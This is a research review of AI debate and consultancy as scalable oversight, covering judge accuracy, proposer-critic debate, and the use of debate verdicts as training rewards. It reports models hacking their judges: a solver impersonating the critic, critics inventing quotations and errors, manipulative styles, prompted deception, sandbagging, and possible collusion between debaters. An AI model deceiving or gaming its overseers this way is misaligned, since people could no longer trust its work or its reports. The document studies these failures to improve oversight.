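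A researcher who had worked on the debate experiments replied that the even split makes the formats comparable. If a consultant chooses the right answer 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by always agreeing. With an even split, the judge's accuracy shows how much it learns from the exchange. Debaters could also choose their answers, so the fair comparison for open consultancy would be open debate. Roger agreed that debate gains the same benefit when its verdicts train the model that chooses the answer.

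Another commenter doubted that true answers are always easier to defend without an opponent. A non-expert might find a proof that √3 is rational as plausible as a proof that it is irrational, and accept whichever one they were shown. A dishonest open consultant could then argue for either answer, whereas a debate would make the judge compare the two proofs. Roger notes that, on QuALITY at least, consultants defending the right answer remained more convincing even after Khan and colleagues' optimisation. Open consultancy would therefore probably have done better there than the 54% that model judges achieved with forced consultancy.

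Accuracy can also understate how useful a format would be for training. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes comparing the scores an agent receives for arguing truthfully and for lying. Suppose a judge gives a truthful agent's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying agent's answer 0.6. If the judge accepts anything above 0.5, it accepts both answers, and its accuracy in forced consultancy is 50%. But if the reward is the logarithm of the probability, the truthful agent receives log 0.8 − log 0.6 = 0.29 more, so training would still favour truthful arguments.

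## Debates in which the judge sees the whole problem

A judge can have all the relevant evidence and still get the answer wrong, just as a reviewer can read every line of a program and miss the bug. An opponent who only quotes the program gives the reviewer nothing new. In such cases, debate helps only if the opponent's argument makes the error easier to recognise.

### Mixed results with weak judges

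*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, only three of which hid a text from the judge. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic, science and common misconceptions, and one of them used images that the judge could also see. Each question came with the right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judge was either the same model or a weaker one, such as GPT-3.5.

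Debate beat consultancy on every task. But a judge that can see the whole problem can also answer it, so the harder test is whether debate beats the judge working alone. It did when a text was hidden from the judge. On the other tasks it had a small advantage or none, even when the judge was moderately weaker than the debaters. More turns, best-of-N and letting the judge reason first made little difference. The researchers suspect that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, which leaves them poorly prepared to judge debates.

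The results were more encouraging when the model could choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, the judge was as easily convinced when the model had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In open debate, where an opponent defended the other answer, the judge did slightly worse when the model was right but much better when it was wrong. A developer who used verdicts from open debate as rewards would therefore reinforce fewer of the model's mistakes than one who used verdicts from open consultancy.

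### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues also removed the fixed opposition. In their proposer-critic debate, the proposer writes a full solution. The critic, a copy of the same model, examines the solution and says whether it agrees. Both then write two rounds of speeches, working at the same time so that neither sees the other's latest speech first. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct.

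The researchers compared this format with three simpler ones. Open consultancy has no critic. In opening-only debate, the judge sees the solution and the critic's first statement, but no rebuttals. In opening-only consultancy, the judge sees only the problem and the solution, which is close to the usual practice of asking a model to grade an answer.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. The judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less capable. The difference was large on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% alone and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

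The table gives the judges' macro-F1 for each pairing of debater and judge.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Open consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
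| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, consultancy did better in the larger Qwen pairing and debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3, which the researchers treat as the safer estimate.

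Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. On the puzzles, a proposer's explanation helped the judge recognise correct rules but also led it to accept incorrect ones. The critic could counter this by offering a different rule or pointing to a grid that didn't fit. On code, it could supply an input that made the program fail. When the critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong solutions and rarely invented objections to right ones.

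Elasky and colleagues report that the false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points in the three pairings that gained, while the false negative rate stayed roughly flat. These figures appear to be shares of all verdicts, not of the wrong solutions alone. For the larger Qwen pairing, debate raised balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right and on wrong solutions, by 14.3 points. If accuracy on right solutions stayed the same, accuracy on wrong ones must have risen by about 29 points. Wrong solutions made up 26% of the total, so this rise equals about 7.5% of all verdicts, which is close to the reported figures. The false positive rate is usually defined as a share of wrong solutions, and by that definition it fell by much more than the paper reports.

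The measured benefit of debate also depends on the baseline. On competition mathematics, which the researchers added later, the gpt-oss judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.682 with consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution unopposed, to 0.746 with debate. The same judge scored 0.750 when it saw the solution alone, so debate only undid the harm caused by the one-sided defence. The larger Qwen pairing gained on mathematics by either comparison, scoring 0.690 with debate, 0.641 with the solution alone and 0.535 with consultancy.

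### When the critic has a usable advantage

Elasky and colleagues propose that only some pairings gained because the critic needs a "usable advantage". The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony.

A large critic does not always have this advantage. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss critic classified solutions slightly worse than its 20-billion-parameter judge, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pairing was only 0.7 points better than its judge. In the pairings that gained, the critic was clearly better than the judge.

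The debater's advantage at checking over solving does not explain where debate helped. In every pairing, the debater was more accurate at checking solutions than at producing them. It solved 60 to 74% of problems and judged 76 to 91% of solutions correctly, but this gap was large even where debate did nothing. Some of the gap is also built in, because a checker that approved every solution would be right exactly as often as the solver was.

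To measure whether judges checked the critic's claims, the researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. In the three pairings that gained from a critic, the judge had done so in 78–100% of the sampled verdicts, with or without the critic. For the gpt-oss judge, the rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, it fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. Adding a critic seems to have made these weaker judges check less.

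The evidence for the two requirements is uneven. A judge can gain by adopting the view of a better classifier, almost as a matter of arithmetic, but it is much less clear that the judge has to check anything. In all five pairings, a better critic and a careful judge were either both present or both absent, so the data cannot show what a careless judge would do with a good critic. Simply copying the critic would also have produced a gain, and the judges' scores in the successful pairings are consistent with copying, since they ended up within 3 points of their critics'.

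Later figures from the same researchers make it more plausible that judges copy the critic. The judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains part of the drop, but the researchers now think that judges mostly approve the critic's view, despite instructions to verify the solution independently. Copying works when the critic gives its best assessment, but it would be dangerous if the critic had learned to win the debate instead.

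With only five pairings, the study also cannot separate the effect of the proposed condition from that of general capability, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The three pairings that gained were the most capable, and two of those were tested on puzzles rather than code. In a later summary, the researchers put more weight on capability, writing that debate helps once the judge is above a certain threshold. Every judge also came from the same model family as its critic. Related models may interpret each other's arguments unusually well, but they may also miss the same errors, and a critic from another family might raise different objections.

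The rebuttals made almost no difference. In the pairings that gained, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99% of cases. Arnesen and colleagues similarly found that judges who couldn't see the text were as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn ones. A developer grading a single answer could therefore use one solution, one critique and one verdict, much as McAleese and colleagues did with CriticGPT. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which the experiment did not test.

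### Whether this is still debate

In an online discussion of the results, another debate researcher objected that because the critic could agree with the proposer, the setup was a scaffolded grader (a model grader with some extra steps) rather than an adversarial debate. Scalable oversight needs to work against a model that is trying to get a wrong answer accepted, and no model here had that goal. The proposer defended a solution it had written in an attempt to be right, and the critic gave its actual assessment.

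The researchers agreed that their format is not adversarial. They had chosen it to allow a fair comparison with open consultancy, and they plan to train models in both kinds of game. In their adversarial version, one side would win and the other lose when they disagree. When they agree, neither would get a reward, and both would get a penalty if they were wrong. The penalty is meant to stop the critic from approving everything, but applying it requires knowing the right answer.

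The experiment is good evidence that a second opinion helps a weak judge catch honest mistakes, including those in plain view, but given this objection, it provides little evidence about deliberate deception.

The same commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours debate, because it rewards a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split. The researchers checked this by calculating what random verdicts would score. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judge accepted 79.0% of solutions after a debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random verdicts at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a gap of about 0.01, but the actual gap was 0.14. Plain accuracy was also higher after debate, by 7.6 points on code and about 11 points on the puzzles.

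### When a little checking makes things worse

A small experiment posted on a forum tested whether it matters which claims a judge checks, using debates about three fictional worlds. The debaters had a page-long description of the world they were debating. The judge could not read it, but could ask another model a limited number of times whether the description supported a claim. That model could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". Llama 3.3 70B argued both sides of 106 questions, three times each, with one debater defending a plausible wrong answer.

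| Questions allowed | Dishonest side wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

Both judges did worse with a few questions than with none. In about 60% of the larger judge's errors of this kind, the fact-checking model had rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and didn't mention a dispute, so the correct reply was "not addressed", but the model returned "no". The smaller judge usually went wrong by confirming a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusting that debater's whole case.

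The first problem comes largely from an unreliable fact-checker, and a better one might remove it. The second is closer to the tactic in the human debates of 2019, where dishonest debaters built a wrong argument out of true statements. The experiment is too small and artificial to show how common either problem would be. The larger judge was right 98% of the time without access to the facts, so the dishonest side was probably not very skilled, and only 39 debates used the 20-question limit. But the experiment shows that the number of times a judge checks something, which the study of proposers and critics counted, is a poor measure of how well it checks.

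### As the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well debate would work as the gap in ability between debaters and judge grows. They had many models play both roles, gave each model separate Elo ratings as judge and debater, and compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between models' replies.

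On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. Engels and colleagues find this promising, since a good judge might remain effective against very persuasive models. They also expected it, because the debaters oppose each other and a more capable model can argue the honest side better too. The results were similar on two other datasets, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, more capable models were hardly better judges either.

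The researchers used the fitted ratings to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. With an overall gap of 400 rating points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's reply about 91% of the time, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and 9.4% to 13.5% for three other games, including finding backdoors in code.

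The estimate of 51.7% for debate is barely better than guessing, and it moves closer to 50% as the gap widens. It is far higher than the estimates for the other games, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time in debate and would almost never win the others. The estimate is based on straight lines fitted to older models, and on debaters that were only prompted to argue for a side. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the gains in the three successful pairings would persist with a much larger gap.

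### Questions without an answer key

Elasky and colleagues eventually want to use debate for tasks such as designing experiments and choosing research directions, where no program can check the answer. They suggest that a critic could replace a vague overall judgement with specific objections, such as pointing to a hidden confound, but they did not test this. For debate to help with these tasks as it did with code, some model would have to judge such work better than the supervisor does.

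*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures whether models can judge AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 motivating questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

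The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and most others did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time, based on comparing each label with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Agreement was 83% where another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs.

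The models seem to struggle partly because they reward proposals for answering the motivating question, although the instructions told them not to focus on it. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies that it got well under half of the other 18 right. Changing the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60% but did not reliably help the other models.

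Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general agent benchmarks. The lowest score was about 41%. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so a score somewhat below 50% may just reflect guessing. The same uncertainty applies to Fable 5's lead.

If these results hold up, a researcher would do worse adopting a model critic's verdict on a proposal than relying on their own. The critic could still help by pointing out a flaw that the researcher can confirm. Some of the human disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal, which a colleague can easily correct. Others were about whether a technique would work, and discussion did not reliably settle those. Across all confidence levels, agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 53% before it and 49%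 after. It rose only for strongly confident judgements, from 59% to 68%.

These labels record what experienced people preferred, not which proposal would have led to better research. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More time might raise both scores. But labeling would then take more of the researchers' time, making it harder to follow Elasky and colleagues' advice to measure a critic's advantage on the intended task before relying on debate. Ten researchers' work already produced too few reliable pairs to distinguish most models from chance.

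Models do much better at research when they can learn from results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding model ran each experiment and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best human expert on each task (uncertainty interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model in this setup can discover that an idea was bad by trying it, whereas a judge of proposals must decide before anyone runs the experiment.

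## Using debate to train models

Elasky and colleagues used debate as a one-off check, so it didn't change their models. When a developer uses the verdicts as rewards, training pushes the model toward whatever wins the judge's approval, which can lead to judge hacking.

In this kind of training, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, the judge scores each one, and solutions that score above the group's average become more likely. Suppose the model claims to have double-checked its answer in one solution out of 100, and the judge accepts 70% of wrong solutions with that claim but only 40% of those without it. In a one-off test, the claim only raises the overall false positive rate from 40% to 40.3%. But during training, solutions with the claim tend to score higher, so the model makes the claim more often and the false positive rate climbs towards 70%.

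A trick for convincing a judge works on almost any problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw signs of this difference when they trained models on only a fifth of their problems. Models rewarded for matching the answer key lost much of their gain on new problems, but models rewarded by a judge lost less. The researchers conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics.

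A model can learn to exploit a flaw in its judge only if it comes across the flaw often enough during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested a judge that accepted any answer written outside the box where models normally put their final result. The model began to exploit this flaw at step 150 of training, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Without seeding, the model left out the box only five times in 76,800 attempts and never learned the exploit. Tests on a model's ordinary outputs can therefore miss flaws in the judge that become serious later.

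Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained hard enough against any fixed source of reward will find the flaws in that source unless something prevents it. For this reason, Kirchner and colleagues retrained their verifier every round. The DeepMind researchers instead left the judge unchanged and trained an opponent to point out the solver's mistakes.

### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

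The experiment used competition mathematics problems, with the correct answers used only to measure the results. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model acted as both solver and critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

Each debate had three steps:

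1. The solver reasoned privately, then wrote a solution for the others to read.
2. The critic read the problem and the solution, reasoned privately, and wrote a critique within a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. The judge read everything and decided whether the solver's final answer was right. It did this eight times.

The solver's reward was the share of the eight votes that favoured it, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If six votes favoured the solver, it got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. To train the solver, the researchers compared several solutions to one problem, each followed by its own critique. To train the critic, they compared several critiques of a single solution.

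They compared debate with two simpler kinds of training. In one, a standard method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge rewarded the solver without hearing from a critic. In the other, the reward came from the answer key, so the results give an approximate upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

### What the critic prevented

With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also fell. The solver had learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. The prompts call the critic Bob, and the solver's wrong solution to the puzzle about the secretary's letters includes the words "Bob can't find flaws". Such impersonations appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The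 judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's performance held up for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between the other two:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

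The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method whose accuracy then falls is risky even if the peak is high.

The 45% is also a rough figure. Only one run used the answer key. If its true peak were 75.9%, the bottom of the estimated range, the same gain would be 66% of the gap. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

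The critic may not account for all of the delay in judge hacking, because the solver also trained more slowly when there was a critic. To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Slower training would probably delay judge hacking even without a critic.

Still, some critiques helped. One problem asked for the minimum of a product of two expressions that always add up to 8. The solver found a lower bound for one expression, assumed that the expression could equal this bound, and calculated a minimum of about 15.86. The critic objected that no positive numbers make the expression that small. The judge confirmed this and rejected the solution. The answer looked plausible because the true minimum is about 15.97, and the judge might well have missed the gap in the argument without the critique.

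Two simpler remedies did worse than the plain judge. When the judge had to choose between two solutions, the solver learned to hack the judge faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the solver write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the decline that followed steeper. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

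### Rebuttals for a weaker judge

Rebuttals had made almost no difference in one-off debates. Kenton and colleagues tested them in training with a deliberately weakened judge, which could not reason before its verdict and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. The judge was least reliable on its own, more reliable with a critic, and most reliable when the solver could also answer the critique. The solver's accuracy rose in the same order.

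With the rebuttal, the weakened judge trained a solver nearly as accurate as the one the normal judge had trained with a single critique. The normal judge did not improve with a rebuttal in preliminary tests, apparently because its performance was already stable. An extra turn can therefore partly make up for a weaker judge, though it adds computation to training.

### Whether the judge or the gap sets the pace

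The weakened judge was also easier to hack. This may be because the gap in ability between solver and judge had widened, or because the judge had become worse at recognising wrong answers, however capable the solver was. Weakening the judge does both, so the DeepMind result fits either explanation.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by pairing two small solvers with several judges. The solvers had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained on school word problems without a critic. For each of 12 pairings, Wang measured how much of the room for additional false positives the solver had used up:

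(current false positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate)

The smaller solver raised the false positive rate of one 3-billion-parameter judge from about 27% to 86%, which is roughly 81% of the largest possible increase (59 of 73 percentage points).

Better judges were fooled less. Wang measured a judge's quality before training by how often it scored a right answer above a wrong one, and found a correlation of −0.69 between this and how badly the solver eventually fooled the judge. Within each family of models, the larger judge was fooled less, but size did not predict this well across families. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up at 37%, 67% and 85% on the measure above. With the worst judge, the smaller solver's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept every answer.

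The evidence on speed is weaker. If the gap between judge and solver determines how quickly the solver fools the judge, a judge with a larger lead should take longer to fool. But in one comparison that Wang planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner, after about 26 steps instead of 90. The same was true in a second planned comparison. However, 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the gap statistically from that of the judge's quality, because the gap is calculated from that quality.

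The study also provides little evidence about judges that are weaker than the solver, like those in the DeepMind experiment. Only one judge was smaller than its solver, and it could solve the problems about as well. Even so, the results suggest that being more capable than the solver isn't enough to keep a judge from accepting wrong solutions. The strongest judge in the Qwen2.5 family accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 pictures and got 31 instead of 41.

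### A solver told to be wrong

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether debate training could correct a solver prompted to mislead. The prompt told it to hide a subtle mistake in each solution and give a wrong final answer. Its accuracy started much lower than usual but recovered to about the same peak. Late in training, the solver ignored the instruction and solved the problems normally.

Most of this recovery came from the reward for approval, not from debate. The recovery also happened with the judge alone, but the judge's performance then declined as before. Debate again kept that performance more stable. The researchers suggest that solving a problem correctly was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

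Another version used the weakened judge and prompted the critic to mislead as well. The solver reached roughly the same peak accuracy, but the judge performed worse. The critic invented arithmetic errors, the judge accepted them as real, and training never corrected this.

The researchers call prompted misalignment "a relatively mild stress test". The prompt did not remove the solver's habit of answering correctly, and the solver followed the prompt clumsily. It once wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Another time, its working showed that its method had found no valid solution, but it answered 1024 anyway. A disposition trained into a model may be harder to remove. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found in 2026 that models trained to underperform unlearned the behavior more slowly with weaker judges and longer debates.

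Debate also depends on both players trying to win. Kenton and colleagues note that two copies of an already misaligned model could cooperate to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting with a model that doesn't collude and training it so that neither copy gains by colluding.

### How the critic exploited the judge

The default prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did, because the reward favours objecting. If the critic confirms a correct solution, all eight votes will probably go to the solver and the critic will get nothing, whereas a weak objection that changes one vote gets it 1/8. A different prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, led to the same behaviour.

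With the normal judge, this was mostly harmless. The critic pointed out steps the solver had skipped, or complained about ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints sometimes won a vote but rarely a majority. On a problem about logarithms, the critic claimed the solver had contradicted itself over a special case. The judge worked through the solution, found that the solver had handled the case properly, and accepted the answer.

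The weakened judge was much easier to mislead. The critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and wrote in bold and capital letters. When the solver was given a rebuttal, it used similar tactics, but the judge's verdicts still improved, perhaps because the rebuttal drew the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, even with the normal judge, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. When the critic always wins, right and wrong solutions both get zero reward, so the solver has nothing to learn from.

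The critic has an advantage because it speaks after seeing the solution. It can choose an objection that suits that solution, while the solver has to write something that will withstand any objection. A word limit reduces this advantage, but it also stops the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

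A more direct solution would be to reward the critic for leading the judge to the truth. The researchers tried this with a fixed solver and the answer key. The critic learned to say whether a solution was right reasonably well, but improved slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. It could evidently recognise many errors that it couldn't get the judge to accept, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or rarely changed. Improving the critic may therefore be of limited use unless the judge improves too.

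### Two other experiments

Another group of researchers, who posted their results on a forum in 2026, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both solver and critic on competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Training with debate produced more accurate solutions than training with the judge alone, though less accurate ones than training with the answer key. But after about 50 training steps with the longer version of the debate, the judge began to reject many correct solutions.

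The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version, it first agreed with the solver and then attacked the solution in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The results come from a single run of each kind, and the researchers had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the judge alone. When they used a judge as capable as the solver, debate had no clear advantage.

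Solutions can improve even when the judge rejects most of the right ones, as long as it accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. If it accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, for example, the solver keeps learning. This difference disappears if the critic gets the judge to reject everything, which is probably why accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind runs without word limits.

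Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same question in 2026 using best-of-N sampling as a stand-in for training. It used 28 problems that involved programming, visual puzzles and proofs in Lean. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model scored every exchange, and the researchers then calculated which solutions would win as each side chose from more samples.

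Suppose that a wrong solution gets scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 after three different critiques, and a right one gets 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. With a randomly chosen critique, the wrong solution scores slightly higher on average (0.60 against 0.57), but with the most damaging critique of each, the right solution scores much higher (0.5 against 0.1). If training the critic matters, selecting stronger critiques should lead to better solutions.

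Without a critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score made them more convincing but less accurate on the programming tasks. Adding a critic that was told to attack the solution, but was not optimised further, prevented this. Selecting the strongest critiques made no clear difference overall. Rebuttals helped with programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the Lean proofs, where letting the solver reason at greater length helped more than debate.

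A follow-up comment on the results helps explain why stronger critiques added so little. With ten critiques, the researchers can average the judge's scores over all of them, which reduces noise, or pick the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique had almost none, except on programming with rebuttals.

The method can't rule out a modest benefit from optimising the critic, because its estimates became noisier as selection became stricter. It also chooses among solutions to one question at a time, so it can't reproduce a habit learned on one question that carries over to others, such as impersonating the judge.

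### Why the results differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | The forum experiment | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-N |
| Tasks | Mathematics with room to improve | Mathematics the model had largely mastered | Mixed tasks, at most 60% solved |
| Length of a critique | Up to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words | One to three paragraphs |
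| Accuracy of solutions with a critic | Higher | Higher with the weak judge | Mostly higher |
| Effect of training or optimising the critic | Needed, in preliminary tests | No comparison with a fixed critic | No clear effect |

The difficulty of the problems may explain part of the difference. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in the forum experiment had largely mastered its problems before training began. If a solver is right 95% of the time, a critic can win only 5% of debates with honest objections, and to win more it has to get correct solutions rejected. When a quarter or more of the solutions are wrong, as in the DeepMind experiment, the critic can win many more debates by finding real errors.

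The rules also differed. The forum experiment's critic could write much more, and it spoke last in the version with the worst judging. DeepMind's critics had at most 150 words, and the judge was stronger. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most. The forum experiment's write-up suggests having both sides make their final statements simultaneously, or penalising the critic when the solver can show that an objection is spurious.

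The disagreement about the critic's training is harder to resolve. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, fixed critics did no better than the judge alone, while Arcadia Alignment's fixed critics gave nearly all of the benefit. One possible reason is that a solver needs many training steps to learn what a fixed critic misses, and best-of-N applies too little optimisation pressure for that. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that optimising the critic may help only once the solver has learned to beat an ordinary one. Comparing fixed and trained critics in full training runs, with the same judge and tasks, would test this.

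Elasky and colleagues proposed that the critic must also be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. On some of the programming tasks, a strong critique gave an input on which the program failed. Where no critique could do this, selecting the strongest critique sometimes made the chosen solutions less accurate.

### Accurate solutions from dishonest debates

Kenton and colleagues don't require the critic to be honest, because after training they use only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They would consider debate to be working correctly even if the critic lied, as long as the solver learned to give right answers.

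One of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows how a bad argument can lead to the right reward. A program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The solver had guessed a formula that matched the sample case. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. One critique also gave 6 and concluded that the formula had matched by accident, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critique gave the correct value as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct value is 5, because it takes two moves to visit one neighbour and return, and three more on average to reach the other. The judge was therefore right to reject the program, but did so because of a false calculation.

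Critiques like this can still improve the solver if they succeed more often against wrong solutions than right ones. But the solver's accuracy is a narrow measure, because a solution can reach the right answer through invalid steps. Late in debate training, the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The solver and critic also share weights, so users receive a model that has been rewarded for misleading a judge, at least when it plays the critic. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception and similar behaviour to future work.

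The critic's honesty matters more if a developer also uses debates after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest occasionally running the full debate on a deployed model's answers to catch undesirable behaviour. The judge would have to rely on the critic's claims, and a critic that had learned to invent quotations would raise false alarms about good answers as readily as it exposed bad ones.

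## Human judges: prior beliefs and persuasive style

The judges in these training experiments were all models. Where developers don't trust a model's verdict, people have to judge, and they usually have prior opinions about the question. The human judges in the hidden-text studies had almost no prior opinions because the questions were about stories they hadn't read. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

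Two studies from October 2026 seem to disagree about how much judges' prior beliefs and debaters' persuasive style matter in debate. In one, people who read a debate corrected many of their mistaken beliefs. In the other, people leaned towards whichever side argued more manipulatively. These results can both be true, since a judge can learn from a debate and still be swayed by a debater's style.

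### Learning from a debate or knowing the answer already

A judge who picks the right answer after a debate may have already known it. Carro, Mester and colleagues therefore questioned judges before and after the debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and controlled nuclear fusion.

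Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft or that they have never managed to build a reliable one. The researchers called those who chose the true statement "grounded" and the others "erroneous", and kept the groups roughly equal. Participants then chose between two specific statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that the government had paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Finally, they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about the specific statements, and chose again.

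Comparing people's answers before and after a debate separates what they learned from what they already knew. It also shows whether the debate mostly corrected mistakes or led people to abandon correct answers. Of the 92 people who read a debate, 19 switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it, raising accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Of the 80 people who questioned a single consultant instead, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

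| Format | General belief | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

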